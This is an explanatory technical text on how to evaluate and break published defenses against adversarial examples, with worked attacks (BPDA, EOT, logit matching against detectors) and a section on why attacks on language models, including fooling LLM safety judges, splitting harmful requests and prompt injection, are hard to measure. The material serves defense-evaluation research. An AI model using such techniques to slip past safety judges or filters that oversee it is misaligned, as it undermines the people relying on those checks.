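| Common severe flaws | Any one of them can invalidate the whole claim | No precise threat model, no adaptive attack, no clean accuracy, failed sanity tests on the attack |
| Common pitfalls | They can hide a defense that does not work, but some do not apply to large groups of defenses | No attack that works without gradients, no transfer attack, an attack stopped too early, a comparison with a defense already broken |
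| Special cases | They matter for a smaller share of evaluations | No attempt at a mathematical proof, no test with random noise, no test with parts of the defense removed |

Carlini and colleagues included each item on the list because they knew of several broken evaluations in which it would have exposed the flaw. Even so, they call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could probably pass them all. Mądry and colleagues' evaluation of adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known at the time, did not satisfy every item. The first item is a warning against following the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues dated this version February 2019 and expected the common mistakes to change after that.

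NIST's 2025 taxonomy has no comparable checklist, but Vassilev and colleagues reach similar conclusions about evaluation. They want researchers to try to break the defenses they propose, since a defense must also withstand unforeseen attacks. They acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, and blame the difficulty for defenses that look powerful at first but soon fail. They also complain that results from different papers routinely cannot be compared, because the field lacks reliable benchmarks and researchers start from different assumptions.

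They also recommend measuring robustness, accuracy and other desirable properties together and plotting them against each other. A defense with 87% clean and 46% robust accuracy is better than one with 85% and 40%. If the second defense had 90% and 40% instead, neither would be better overall, and the choice would depend on the use.

### Why generative models are harder

An image classifier has a short list of labels, and attacks on it have a natural limit. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack, so researchers limit how much an attacker can change the image in order to keep the correct label the same. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that language models have neither a short list of outputs nor a natural limit on the attacker. Developers want a language model never to produce harmful text,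 whatever the input, so there is no original input to stay close to and any prompt is allowed. That makes it unclear which prompts should count as attacks. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has just typed produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness.

Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the language model or delete parts of it. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from the model doesn't care whether these changes destroy its other abilities. Such attacks would be pointless to study on an image classifier, because anyone can retrain one to be wrong.

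"Harmful" has no formal definition either, so researchers often ask a second language model to judge the output. Many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may also fool the judge along with the target. If the defense filters its output with the same judge, it gets a perfect score because it has already blocked everything the judge would flag. It is just as hard to measure how much a defense reduces a model's usefulness, but this matters because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing every request.

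Companies update many leading models without announcing it, so an evaluator may not know which version they attacked, and nobody else can repeat the test.

Rando and colleagues argue that a rule never to produce harmful output is hard to define and test, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They are replying to the view that preventing harmful output should be easier than classifying images robustly, since the developer only has to rule out one kind of behavior in every context. They accept loosely defined attacks as evidence when the danger is clear and immediate, but for scientific progress they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, like the small pixel changes once used to define attacks on images. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, is closer to such a problem than most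 attacks, because an evaluator can often check directly whether the agent carried out the forbidden action, such as sending an email.

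## Studying a defense before attacking it

To design an attack for a specific defense, an evaluator first has to find out how the defense works and where it might fail. Researchers who broke defenses usually published little about this stage, since they mainly wanted to show that a defense was ineffective. Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry made the process of designing attacks the main subject of a study they released in February 2020 and published later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They broke thirteen published defenses and described how they arrived at each attack, including the attempts that failed.

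### The thirteen defenses

All thirteen defenses had recently passed peer review at ICLR, NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Tramèr and colleagues picked them to illustrate a wide range of ideas, such as ensembles of networks, detectors that reject suspicious inputs, and random changes to the image. They attacked each defense within the threat model its inventors chose, and reported on every defense they selected, whatever the outcome. For each one, they wrote down what they first suspected and which experiments they ran, so a reader can see why a plausible attack failed and what they changed.

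The four researchers wanted to know whether defenses had improved since the ICLR 2018 study. Carlini (2020) recalls in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that he expected the answer to be "undeniably". In one respect they had improved, since by his count only three of the thirteen papers lacked an adaptive attack. The other ten tried adaptive attacks but failed to find strong ones. The study is therefore mostly about how honest attempts at adaptive attacks fail.

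### The order of work

Tramèr and colleagues worked through each defense in roughly this order.

1. Read the paper for reasons the defense might fail.
2. Read the code to find out what the defense really does to an input at test time.
3. Write down hypotheses about which attacks should work.
4. Rerun the inventors' own attack and check that it gives the accuracy they reported.
5. Try the simplest attack that fits the hypotheses.
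6. Add complexity only if the simple attack fails.

Reading the paper can be enough to show that an evaluation is wrong. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, examined a defense whose developers reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. As in the DEEPSEC case, this budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same gray square, so a classifier of ten digits can be right only about 10% of the time. In another experiment, the developers reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. A competent attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The developers explained that their defense removes noise from its inputs, but Carlini replied that doing nothing would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

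He could not tell from either number where the mistake was, so he read the code. The inventors' attack used a substitute for the gradient of the step that transforms the image. That technique is meant for steps with no usable gradient, but this step had one. Carlini removed the substitute by editing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The inventors answered that their released code was incomplete and added a component that the paper had never described. This component rounded numbers, which does block gradients, so this time the attack needed a stand-in for the rounding step. Carlini added one, again in one line, and broke the second version. A third version changed about 300 lines of code, and he broke it by disabling one of them. An evaluator could not have learned what any of these later versions did from the paper alone.

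Tramèr and colleagues argued that an evaluator learns more from a defense's code than from the paper's imperfect description of it. But the code is often hard to run. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 varied defense papers with public code for a test of AI agents. They could get the defenses from only 46 of the papers to work after a few hours' effort on each. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions, so they are not evidence for or against the soundness of the defenses.

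A useful hypothesis identifies a weakness and predicts what an attack on it will do. Suppose the evaluator reads the code and finds that a defense rounds every pixel value before classifying the truck image from the earlier examples. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so the evaluator might predict that ordinary PGD will fail and that PGD with a stand-in gradient for the rounding step will succeed. If both fail, either something else in the defense is stopping the second attack or that attack has a bug, and the evaluator can investigate which.

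Rerunning the attack from the original paper helps an evaluator catch mistakes in their setup. If the paper reported 60% accuracy under PGD and the evaluator's copy gives 35%, the evaluator may have loaded the wrong weights or left out part of the defense. Until the evaluator explains the difference, breaking that copy would be weak evidence against the published defense.

*AutoAdvExBench* divides the simplest attack into four sequential tasks, modeled on how a person breaks a defense. The attacker gets the defended model to run on an image, makes the model differentiable, takes one FGSM step to check that the gradient points in a useful direction, and repeats the step many times. Making the model differentiable is often the hardest task, because many defenses change the image before classification or alter the network in ways that block gradients.

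### One break, timed

*Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) shows how long each part of this work can take. Carlini recorded his screen from when he first opened the code of a defense that a leading computer-security conference was about to publish. The defense plants "trapdoors" in a network that are meant to draw in an attacker's search, so that it produces images a detector can recognize.

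The table gives the detector's performance as the area under its ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Time from the start | Work | AUC at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–26 minutes | Understand the defense and set up the code | – |
| 26–59 minutes | Write standard PGD and confirm that it matches the paper's result | As in the paper |
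| 59–72 minutes | Tune the attack and slightly change its loss | 0.40 |
| 74–116 minutes | Switch between two losses, depending on what the image already fools | 0.25 |
| 116–142 minutes | Adjust more settings and run the attack for longer | 0.017 |

Carlini spent almost an hour of the 142 minutes on preparation and on matching a known result. When the AUC first fell below 0.5, he stopped to check his adversarial images on a fresh copy of the defense's code. He dropped some later changes that did not help. By the end, the detector almost always scored the adversarial images as less suspicious than the clean ones.

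He concluded that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break a published defense, and that the work is often mechanical. But he had broken more than 30 published defenses by 2024, so his speed is a poor guide to how long others would take.

### Seven themes

Tramèr and colleagues sorted what they learned from the thirteen attacks into seven themes and put simplicity first. A simpler attack is easier to debug, and its failure is easier to interpret. Suppose a defense has a classifier and two detectors, and the attacker uses a weighted sum of three loss terms, one for each. Fixing one weight and trying ten values for each of the other two takes 100 runs. If all of them fail, the evaluator still can't tell whether the defense is robust or the weights were wrong.

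The attack should target the full defense, or a function very close to it. If a defense blurs an image before classifying it, the evaluator should include the blur when computing gradients, because the classifier's gradient alone shows how to fool it on sharp images.

An attack that covers the full defense can still concentrate on some parts more than others. Complicated defenses often depend on one or two components, and focusing on those can make the attack both simpler and stronger. For example, if a defense rejects an image only when two detectors both flag it, an attacker who evades the weaker detector can ignore the other. Evaluators can find such shortcuts only if they know how the parts fit together, which is another reason to read the code.

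The next two themes concern the attack objective, the loss that an attack optimizes in place of the yes-or-no goal of fooling the model. A better objective can greatly increase an attack's success. For instance, optimizing the truck image toward one particular wrong label is sometimes easier than optimizing it away from "truck". Against a detector, the attacker can instead optimize the image so that the network's internal activations on it match those on a real photograph of a frog, to make it look natural to the detector.

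An attack's objective should be consistent, meaning that a better value brings the attack closer to success. A sum of two losses can easily break this rule. Suppose an image already fools the classifier but the detector still flags it, and the attacker tries to raise the sum of the classifier loss, now 2, and the detector loss, now 1. Further steps raise the classifier loss to 9 and lower the detector loss to 0.5. The sum rises from 3 to 9.5, but the image is now further from getting past the detector. An attack can run for thousands of steps this way while appearing to make progress.

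Once the objective is sound, the evaluator should try different ways of optimizing it. More steps or a different step size may be enough. If gradients are unreliable, even an evaluator with white-box access may do better with an attack that only queries the model for scores or labels, although it uses less information.

The last theme applies to defenses that add a new component to adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that such a combination can be less robust than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had been in 2018, although inventors often claim that it is more robust than either method alone. If the new component weakens the attack that generates the training examples, the network trains on weak examples and stays vulnerable to stronger ones. The inventors then need a strong attack on the combined defense before they can train it properly.

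### The result and how far it goes

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended baseline. They sent their findings to the defenses' developers, who confirmed them for twelve of the thirteen.

Most of the breaks by Tramèr and colleagues came from known ways of handling blocked or random gradients, or from tuning PGD. One of their NeurIPS reviewers counted this as a weakness. The complaint about technical novelty is fair, but the use of known methods makes the result worse for the defenses, because their inventors could have run the same attacks before publishing. Carlini was most troubled that the defenses, like earlier ones, failed because they worked by making gradient descent difficult. The inventors knew of this danger and had argued at length that it did not explain their results.

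The same reviewer asked how many of the thirteen defenses needed a tailored attack, if better settings for PGD were enough to break several. Tramèr and colleagues replied with a comparison to AutoAttack, and another reviewer then noted that the adaptive attacks did better in many cases. In the published abstract, Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have worked on every defense and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Researchers have since tested the claim about automation with AI agents.

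The researchers broke all thirteen defenses, but they did not choose them at random, so the result does not measure how often published defenses fail. If they had drawn the papers at random from a large pool, the result would support a failure rate of at least 79% with 95% confidence, because $0.79^{13}$ is about 0.05. Instead, they chose defenses that, in Carlini's words, "looked interesting" and that would teach a range of lessons. A reviewer also pointed out that few of the defenses relied mainly on adversarial training, the approach with the best record.

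Tramèr and colleagues did not claim that the ideas behind the defenses are worthless. A break refutes a particular claim about a particular model. Someone may still find a version of the idea that works, or a narrower threat model in which it helps. For that purpose, one reviewer with a background in security wanted a fuller account of each attacker's access than the label "white-box" gives, because a break that needs less access is a stronger result. The same year, Mahmood and colleagues asked whether defenses that fail against an adaptive white-box attacker might still work against a black-box one.

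## Attacking defenses that disrupt gradients or add randomness

In seven of the thirteen breaks by Tramèr and colleagues, the main difficulty was searching for adversarial examples rather than choosing the objective for the search. PGD needs a gradient that exists, can be computed accurately, stays similar when the defense draws new random numbers, and still points the right way after a small change to the input. Most of the seven defenses removed at least one of these properties. Ensemble Diversity removed none of them, and it failed once the attack ran longer with larger steps.

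### Running the ordinary attack for long enough

Ensemble Diversity trains networks to give different predictions for the wrong labels, and its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training method that would hide gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work with better settings.

Some of the published numbers looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble kept 30.4% accuracy, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model, which would have been a surprising win. PGD was also less effective than a nearly identical attack that starts from the original image instead of a random point. Both attacks took only 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget, so they could move a color value by at most the full budget. The permitted range is twice that wide, so a value that PGD starts near one edge can't reach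 the other.

Tramèr and colleagues then changed the attack a little at a time.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (10 small steps) | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| The different attack repeated a few times | 0% |

Using more than 250 steps made no further difference, which suggested that the search had converged. The different attack was Brendel and Bethge's (B&B), which starts from an image the model already misclassifies, well outside the budget, and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back toward the original image, whereas PGD starts near the original and moves outward. Tramèr and colleagues generated the starting images for B&B with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.15.

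The original evaluation also included many attacks, but three were closely related to PGD and likely to fail together. Adding B&B helped because it searches differently.

### Differentiating the whole defense

The robust sparse Fourier transform is a defense against attackers who can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. It compresses each image to its strongest frequency components, rebuilds an approximate image from them, and classifies the result. Its inventors made adversarial examples for an ordinary classifier and showed that most no longer worked after this processing. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues doubted the claim because changing 25 pixels can make people read a digit differently.

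The attackers found that every step of the defense's processing was already differentiable. They rewrote it in a library that computes gradients automatically, put it in front of the classifier, and ran a standard Carlini and Wagner attack on the combined model. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a model with no defense.

Some defenses are differentiable in theory but not in a computer's arithmetic. The error-correcting codes defense trains many networks, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about the image. Every class has its own pattern of correct answers, and the defense picks the class whose pattern is closest to the networks' outputs. An attacker who changes only one network's answer should therefore fail to change the predicted class.

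The code applied a sigmoid to map each network's raw score to between 0 and 1, took a logarithm, converted the results into probabilities, and took another logarithm to compute the loss. This chain is numerically fragile. For example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sigmoid of 20 to exactly 1, which makes the computed gradient zero.

The defense kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every picture gray. This suggested gradient masking, but the defense's inventors had argued from the same graph that accuracy fell fast enough to rule it out. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced the usual loss with one based on the gap between class scores. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, used five random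 starts for each, and kept any intermediate image that fooled the model.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a similar problem in attacks on ballot classifiers. One attack could set every pixel to any value, yet the classifier still had 16% accuracy because the standard cross-entropy loss gave the attack poor gradients.

### A stand-in for the backward pass

Some components, such as the rounding step in the earlier example, have no useful gradient, no matter how carefully the attacker computes it. For instance, a defense that rounds every color value in the truck image to the nearest multiple of 16 turns both 117 and 119 into 112.

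Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network: a forward pass that calculates the output, and a backward pass that works out how each input value affected it. BPDA runs the real defense on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth function on the backward pass. Let $t$ be the troublesome component, $f$ the classifier behind it and $g$ a differentiable function with $g(x)\approx t(x)$. Then

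$$\nabla_x L\big(f(t(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=t(x)}$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of slopes of $g$. If $t$ merely cleans up the image, so that its output resembles its input, the attacker can use $g(x)=x$. The matrix then disappears from the formula. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original one.

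In the rounding example, the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image. If the gradient is positive for the value 117, PGD moves the value to 119 and then to 121. The defense now rounds it to 128 instead of 112, so the classifier receives a different input.

BPDA works only if $g$ is close to $t$, and because its gradients are still approximate, it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. The attacker must also keep the real component on the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend, which rebuilds images with a generative model before classifying them. Using the stand-in only on the backward pass, they reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

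EMPIR, another of the seven defenses, takes a majority vote among three networks of different precision. One uses full precision, and the other two round their internal values to 2 bits and their weights to 4 and 2 bits, respectively. The EMPIR paper reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1. It did not report an adaptive attack, although its code already contained a BPDA-style gradient for the rounding.

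Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at 0.031, a budget less than a third as large. They knew the average was an imperfect target, since two wrong votes are enough and effort spent on the third network is wasted. They tried it first because it was simple, and it worked well enough that they didn't need a better target.

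Even when an attacker can compute the true gradient, an approximation sometimes works better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that use a neural network to compress and then restore an image. Against one defense, gradients computed through the network were nearly useless, but BPDA worked with either the identity function or a second network as the approximation. Against another, which restores more realistic images, true gradients were the best choice or a close second, except at the large budget of 16/255, where the second network sometimes did better.

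### Averaging over random draws

A randomized defense gives a different gradient each time it runs. Suppose that for one color value in the truck image, the gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 across runs. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, and a single run gives the right sign about 63% of the time, which is not much better than chance. Averaging the gradient over 40 runs raises this to about 98%.

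This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If $r$ stands for the defense's random numbers and $f_r$ for the classifier that results from them, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f_r(x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

The attacker has to sample the defense's randomness again at each step of the attack. The original evaluation of the random resizing defense used a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and Athalye and colleagues found that the resulting images fooled the classifier only under those patterns.

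Averaging the gradient over ten random draws per step can be enough to defeat a randomized defense. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of a network, and its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step computed from one draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws at every step and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

The attacker has to average over the defense's randomness while computing the attack, not afterward. Mixup inference blends the input with other images before classifying it, giving the input 60% of the weight. The main version blends the input separately with each of 15 random images and averages the class scores. Blending shrinks a change of 8 pixel levels to 4.8, and was also meant to disrupt the attack by moving the image far from the original input.

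The adaptive attack in the defense's original paper ran PGD several times on each image and averaged the resulting adversarial examples. If every run follows an unreliable gradient, this average is unlikely to be much better than any single result. The paper's appendix described the better method of averaging gradients within one attack, but the code did not use it. Accuracy was about 57% under the adaptive attack and 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defense, and this small gap made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious.

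Tramèr and colleagues included the defense's blending in the attack, using 15 new images at each of 50 steps. The defense's averaging made the gradient stable enough to follow. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defense.

### Combining the two methods

Attacking ME-Net requires both BPDA and EOT. ME-Net discards a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image with a matrix-estimation method that has no usable gradient. Its inventors ran a thorough evaluation with BPDA, treating the whole process as the identity function. They repeated the attack from several random starts, but used only one random mask at each step. They also designed two attacks, but both were weaker than PGD with BPDA.

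*Stochastic Security* (2020) writes the combined gradient as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{z_i}\,L\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}f(z_j),\,y\right),\qquad z_i=t_{r_i}(x)$$

The attacker processes the image $n$ times and computes the loss from the average of the class scores. The attacker then averages the gradients at the $n$ processed copies and applies the result to the original image.

Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the attack from the ME-Net paper with 200 steps, which left 35% accuracy for the standard model and 50% for an adversarially trained version. Averaging over 40 masks at each step reduced these accuracies to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without ME-Net achieves more than 32%.

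When they looked into why the first attack had not lowered accuracy further, they found that the identity function was a poor approximation of the preprocessing on CIFAR-10, because the reconstruction was closer to the masked image than to the original. But using BPDA only for the reconstruction and an exact gradient for the mask made the attack slightly worse. They then attacked the classifier without the preprocessing and could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked images had made the classifier a little more robust, so a better attack on the full defense probably could not have lowered accuracy much further.

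The choice of gradient matters more for diffusion purification, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps with an image-generating model. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) tested a leading version, DiffPure, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a majority vote over ten purified copies of each image. Accuracy was 72.27% under attack with BPDA and 39.45% with exact gradients through every step. Exact gradients normally take too much memory, so *DiffBreak* saves the intermediate images and recomputes the rest as needed. It also corrects errors in earlier implementations of this approach.

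Researchers disagree about whether averaging gradients across random draws can mislead an attack on diffusion purification. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that it can, because gradients from draws that resist the attack outweigh those from vulnerable draws. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients and found almost no advantage over plain averaging on DiffPure under a majority vote (38.28% against 39.45%, a difference of three images out of 256). On a second defense, DiffHammer did clearly worse than plain averaging.

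Kassis and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks failed because of faulty gradients, not because of averaging, and the majority-vote results support them. But under a stricter count, in which one wrong answer in ten is a failure, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 10.16% against DiffHammer and 17.19% against plain averaging. They attribute the gap to chance, but it amounts to 18 images, so the question is not quite settled.

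EOT also helps little when the random noise is small, because every draw then gives nearly the same gradient. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) cites an earlier finding that EOT helps only when the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.5. The paper's own EOT attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the underlying model.

### Gradients that hold only at one point

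k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) was meant to make gradients useless. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest values, 10% of them in the strongest version, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, and the class scores jump. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the inventors reported 13.1% accuracy for a standard network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

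Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD, ten times as many as in the defense's original evaluation. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss near a few images and found plateaus, with jumps after changes to the image of less than 0.1%. A gradient gives the slope of one plateau but no information about the next.

A staircase has the same problem. Every step is flat, so the slope underfoot is zero, but comparing the height here with the height several steps away shows which way is up. An attacker can make this comparison with finite differences. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual estimate:

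$$\hat{g}(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{F(x+\mu u_i)-F(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

Here $F$ is the attacker's loss, each $u_i$ is a random direction, and $\mu$ sets how far away the attacker looks.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-WTA in 100 steps. At each step, they averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations of the image, with a standard deviation equal to the perturbation budget of 8 pixel levels. Accuracy fell to 0% for the standard network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Their text describes the method as finite differences, but their formula averages ordinary gradients at the perturbed points. Only finite differences capture the jumps between plateaus, so anyone repeating the attack should check the released code.

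### When gradient-free attacks work

A gradient attack is stronger than one that just queries the model only if the gradient is useful. The k-WTA paper assumed it was always stronger. If a defense rounds its class scores to the sixth decimal place, for example, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the scores still change with the image, and an attacker can compare them to work out how to alter it. Attacks that use only the final label can also match gradient attacks if they run until they converge.

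Transfer attacks are a poor substitute for attacks that query the model directly. The k-WTA paper described transferring adversarial examples from an independently trained copy of the model as the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues reply that two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally, and that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can therefore rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

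Gradient-free attacks do badly against randomness, because the attacker can't tell whether a change in the score came from the image or the noise. The ME-Net paper reported that its defense resisted one score-based and one label-based attack, but this is weak evidence that a randomized defense is robust. Averaging helps here too, but it requires more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) combined Square, a gradient-free attack that tries random square patches, with repeated queries for each candidate image. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against a defense that adds noise to the input. The paper's own defense, which multiplies the class scores by a random number, held up better.

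Averaging does not help if the defense distorts the scores in the same way every time. The AAA defense changes the scores it returns so that an attacker who is making progress often sees scores that suggest the opposite. *Dashed Line Defense* lowered AAA's accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5% by searching for lower losses until progress stopped, then for higher ones, and continuing to alternate. Javeri and colleagues propose a defense that chooses a distortion pointing away from the true gradient but leaves the top label unchanged.

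Neither defense changes the top label, so neither hinders label-only attacks like the one Croce and colleagues used. A white-box attacker can also skip the distortion.

Each kind of attack misses some weaknesses, so some researchers who propose defenses now use more than one kind. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests a discontinuous classifier with BPDA, attacks built on two substitute models, and Square, and reports the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

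### The same tactics on a newer defense

"Ensemble everything everywhere" attracted cautious enthusiasm because it appeared to be robust without adversarial training. The defense makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and collects predictions from several layers of the network. It combines these predictions with an operation called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers. In the paper's own tests, an attack that could change a blank image without limit produced an image that looked like the target class, an effect previously seen in robust models.

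In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its official code and attacked it on 100 images from each dataset, using perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
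| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more draws, other settings and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an average. BPDA replaces a component only on the backward pass, but this attack replaced CrossMax on both passes and then transferred the finished images to the real defense. Athalye and colleagues had found that replacing a component on both passes often fails. It probably worked here because CrossMax and averaging usually favor the same classes. EOT needed many random draws, and its results improved steadily up to about 100 draws per step.

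The first version of the evaluation reported a more complete break, but its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the final changes were up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the mistake, and the figures in the table come from the corrected attack. To prevent a repeat, Zhang and colleagues saved their adversarial images to disk and checked them with a separate program that contained only the original defense and the data.

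## Choosing what the attack should optimize

PGD raises whatever loss the attacker gives it. With good gradients and enough steps, it will find an image with a high loss, but that image may not fool the defense if the loss is a poor measure of the attack's success. In the other six of the thirteen breaks, Tramèr and colleagues mainly had to find a better objective.

Suppose an attacker's optimizer always found the image with the highest loss within the perturbation budget. If the objective is a poor proxy for success, that image may not fool the defense even though other images within the budget would. More steps, restarts and cleaner gradients can't fix this.

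For an ordinary classifier, the margin is a consistent objective, one whose value rises only as the attack gets closer to success:

$$m(x')=\max_{i\neq y} z(x')_i - z(x')_y$$

Here $z(x')_i$ is the raw score, or logit, for class $i$, and $y$ is the correct label. The margin is positive exactly when a wrong label has a higher logit than the correct one.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. It is not strictly consistent, meaning that a higher loss does not always indicate a more successful attack. If a ten-class classifier gives an altered truck image a 30% probability of being a truck and about 8% for each other label, the loss is 1.20, but the classifier is still right. If it gives a second altered image 45% for "truck" and 55% for "frog", it is wrong, even though the loss is only 0.80. This seldom matters on an undefended network,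 because PGD can usually push the probability of "truck" below 10%, which guarantees that another label is ahead. It matters much more when the attacker also has to get past a detector.

### Matching a real image

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the class scores change. They expected noise to leave a clean image's scores about the same, but to partly undo an adversarial change and move the scores back toward the true class. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99% of adversarial images made with PGD and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean images.

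Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies at every step. Carlini and Wagner had used the same approach in 2017 to cut another randomized detector's success to 2%. It was much less effective against the new detector, which still had a detection rate of 71.4% with 4.5% false positives. Roth and colleagues had also tried computing gradients through the test itself, but averaging worked better.

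To find out why these attacks failed, Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's statistic into two parts. Let $y$ now stand for the label the classifier predicts, $i$ for any other label and $\delta$ for the noise. Then

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z(x)_y-z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

The detector rejects the image if this sum exceeds a threshold for any $i$. The term $s_1$ measures sensitivity to noise and is large if noise tends to put label $i$ ahead. The term $s_2$ measures confidence and is large if the predicted label is far ahead on the image without noise.

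The numbers below are invented for illustration. The attacker wants the classifier to label a truck as a frog. Here $i$ is "truck" and the threshold is 3.

| Image labeled "frog" | Sensitivity $s_1$ | Confidence $s_2$ | Sum | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real frog | −7 | 8 | 1 | No |
| Truck altered by PGD | −18 | 30 | 12 | Yes |
| Truck altered as little as possible | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
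| Truck altered by PGD, averaged over noise | −25 | 30 | 5 | Yes |
| Truck altered to match a real frog's scores | −7 | 8 | 1 | No |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier is fooled, so the classifier labels its images with abnormally high confidence. Attacks that search for the smallest change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stop just past the boundary between two labels, so a little noise pushes the image back across it. Averaging PGD over noise lowers $s_1$ but does not limit $s_2$.

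A successful image therefore has to be about as stable and about as confident as a natural one. Instead of writing a loss term for each requirement, Tramèr and colleagues picked a real image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimize

$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

Logit matching is a form of feature matching. If an attack makes the network's internal values match those of a real image, any statistic that a detector computes from them should look normal too.

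The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A more computationally intensive version, which combines ten sources of noise, caught 10%. When the attackers also averaged the matching objective over the noise (EOT), detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flagged real photographs. Averaging had failed in the original evaluation because that evaluation applied it to the wrong objective.

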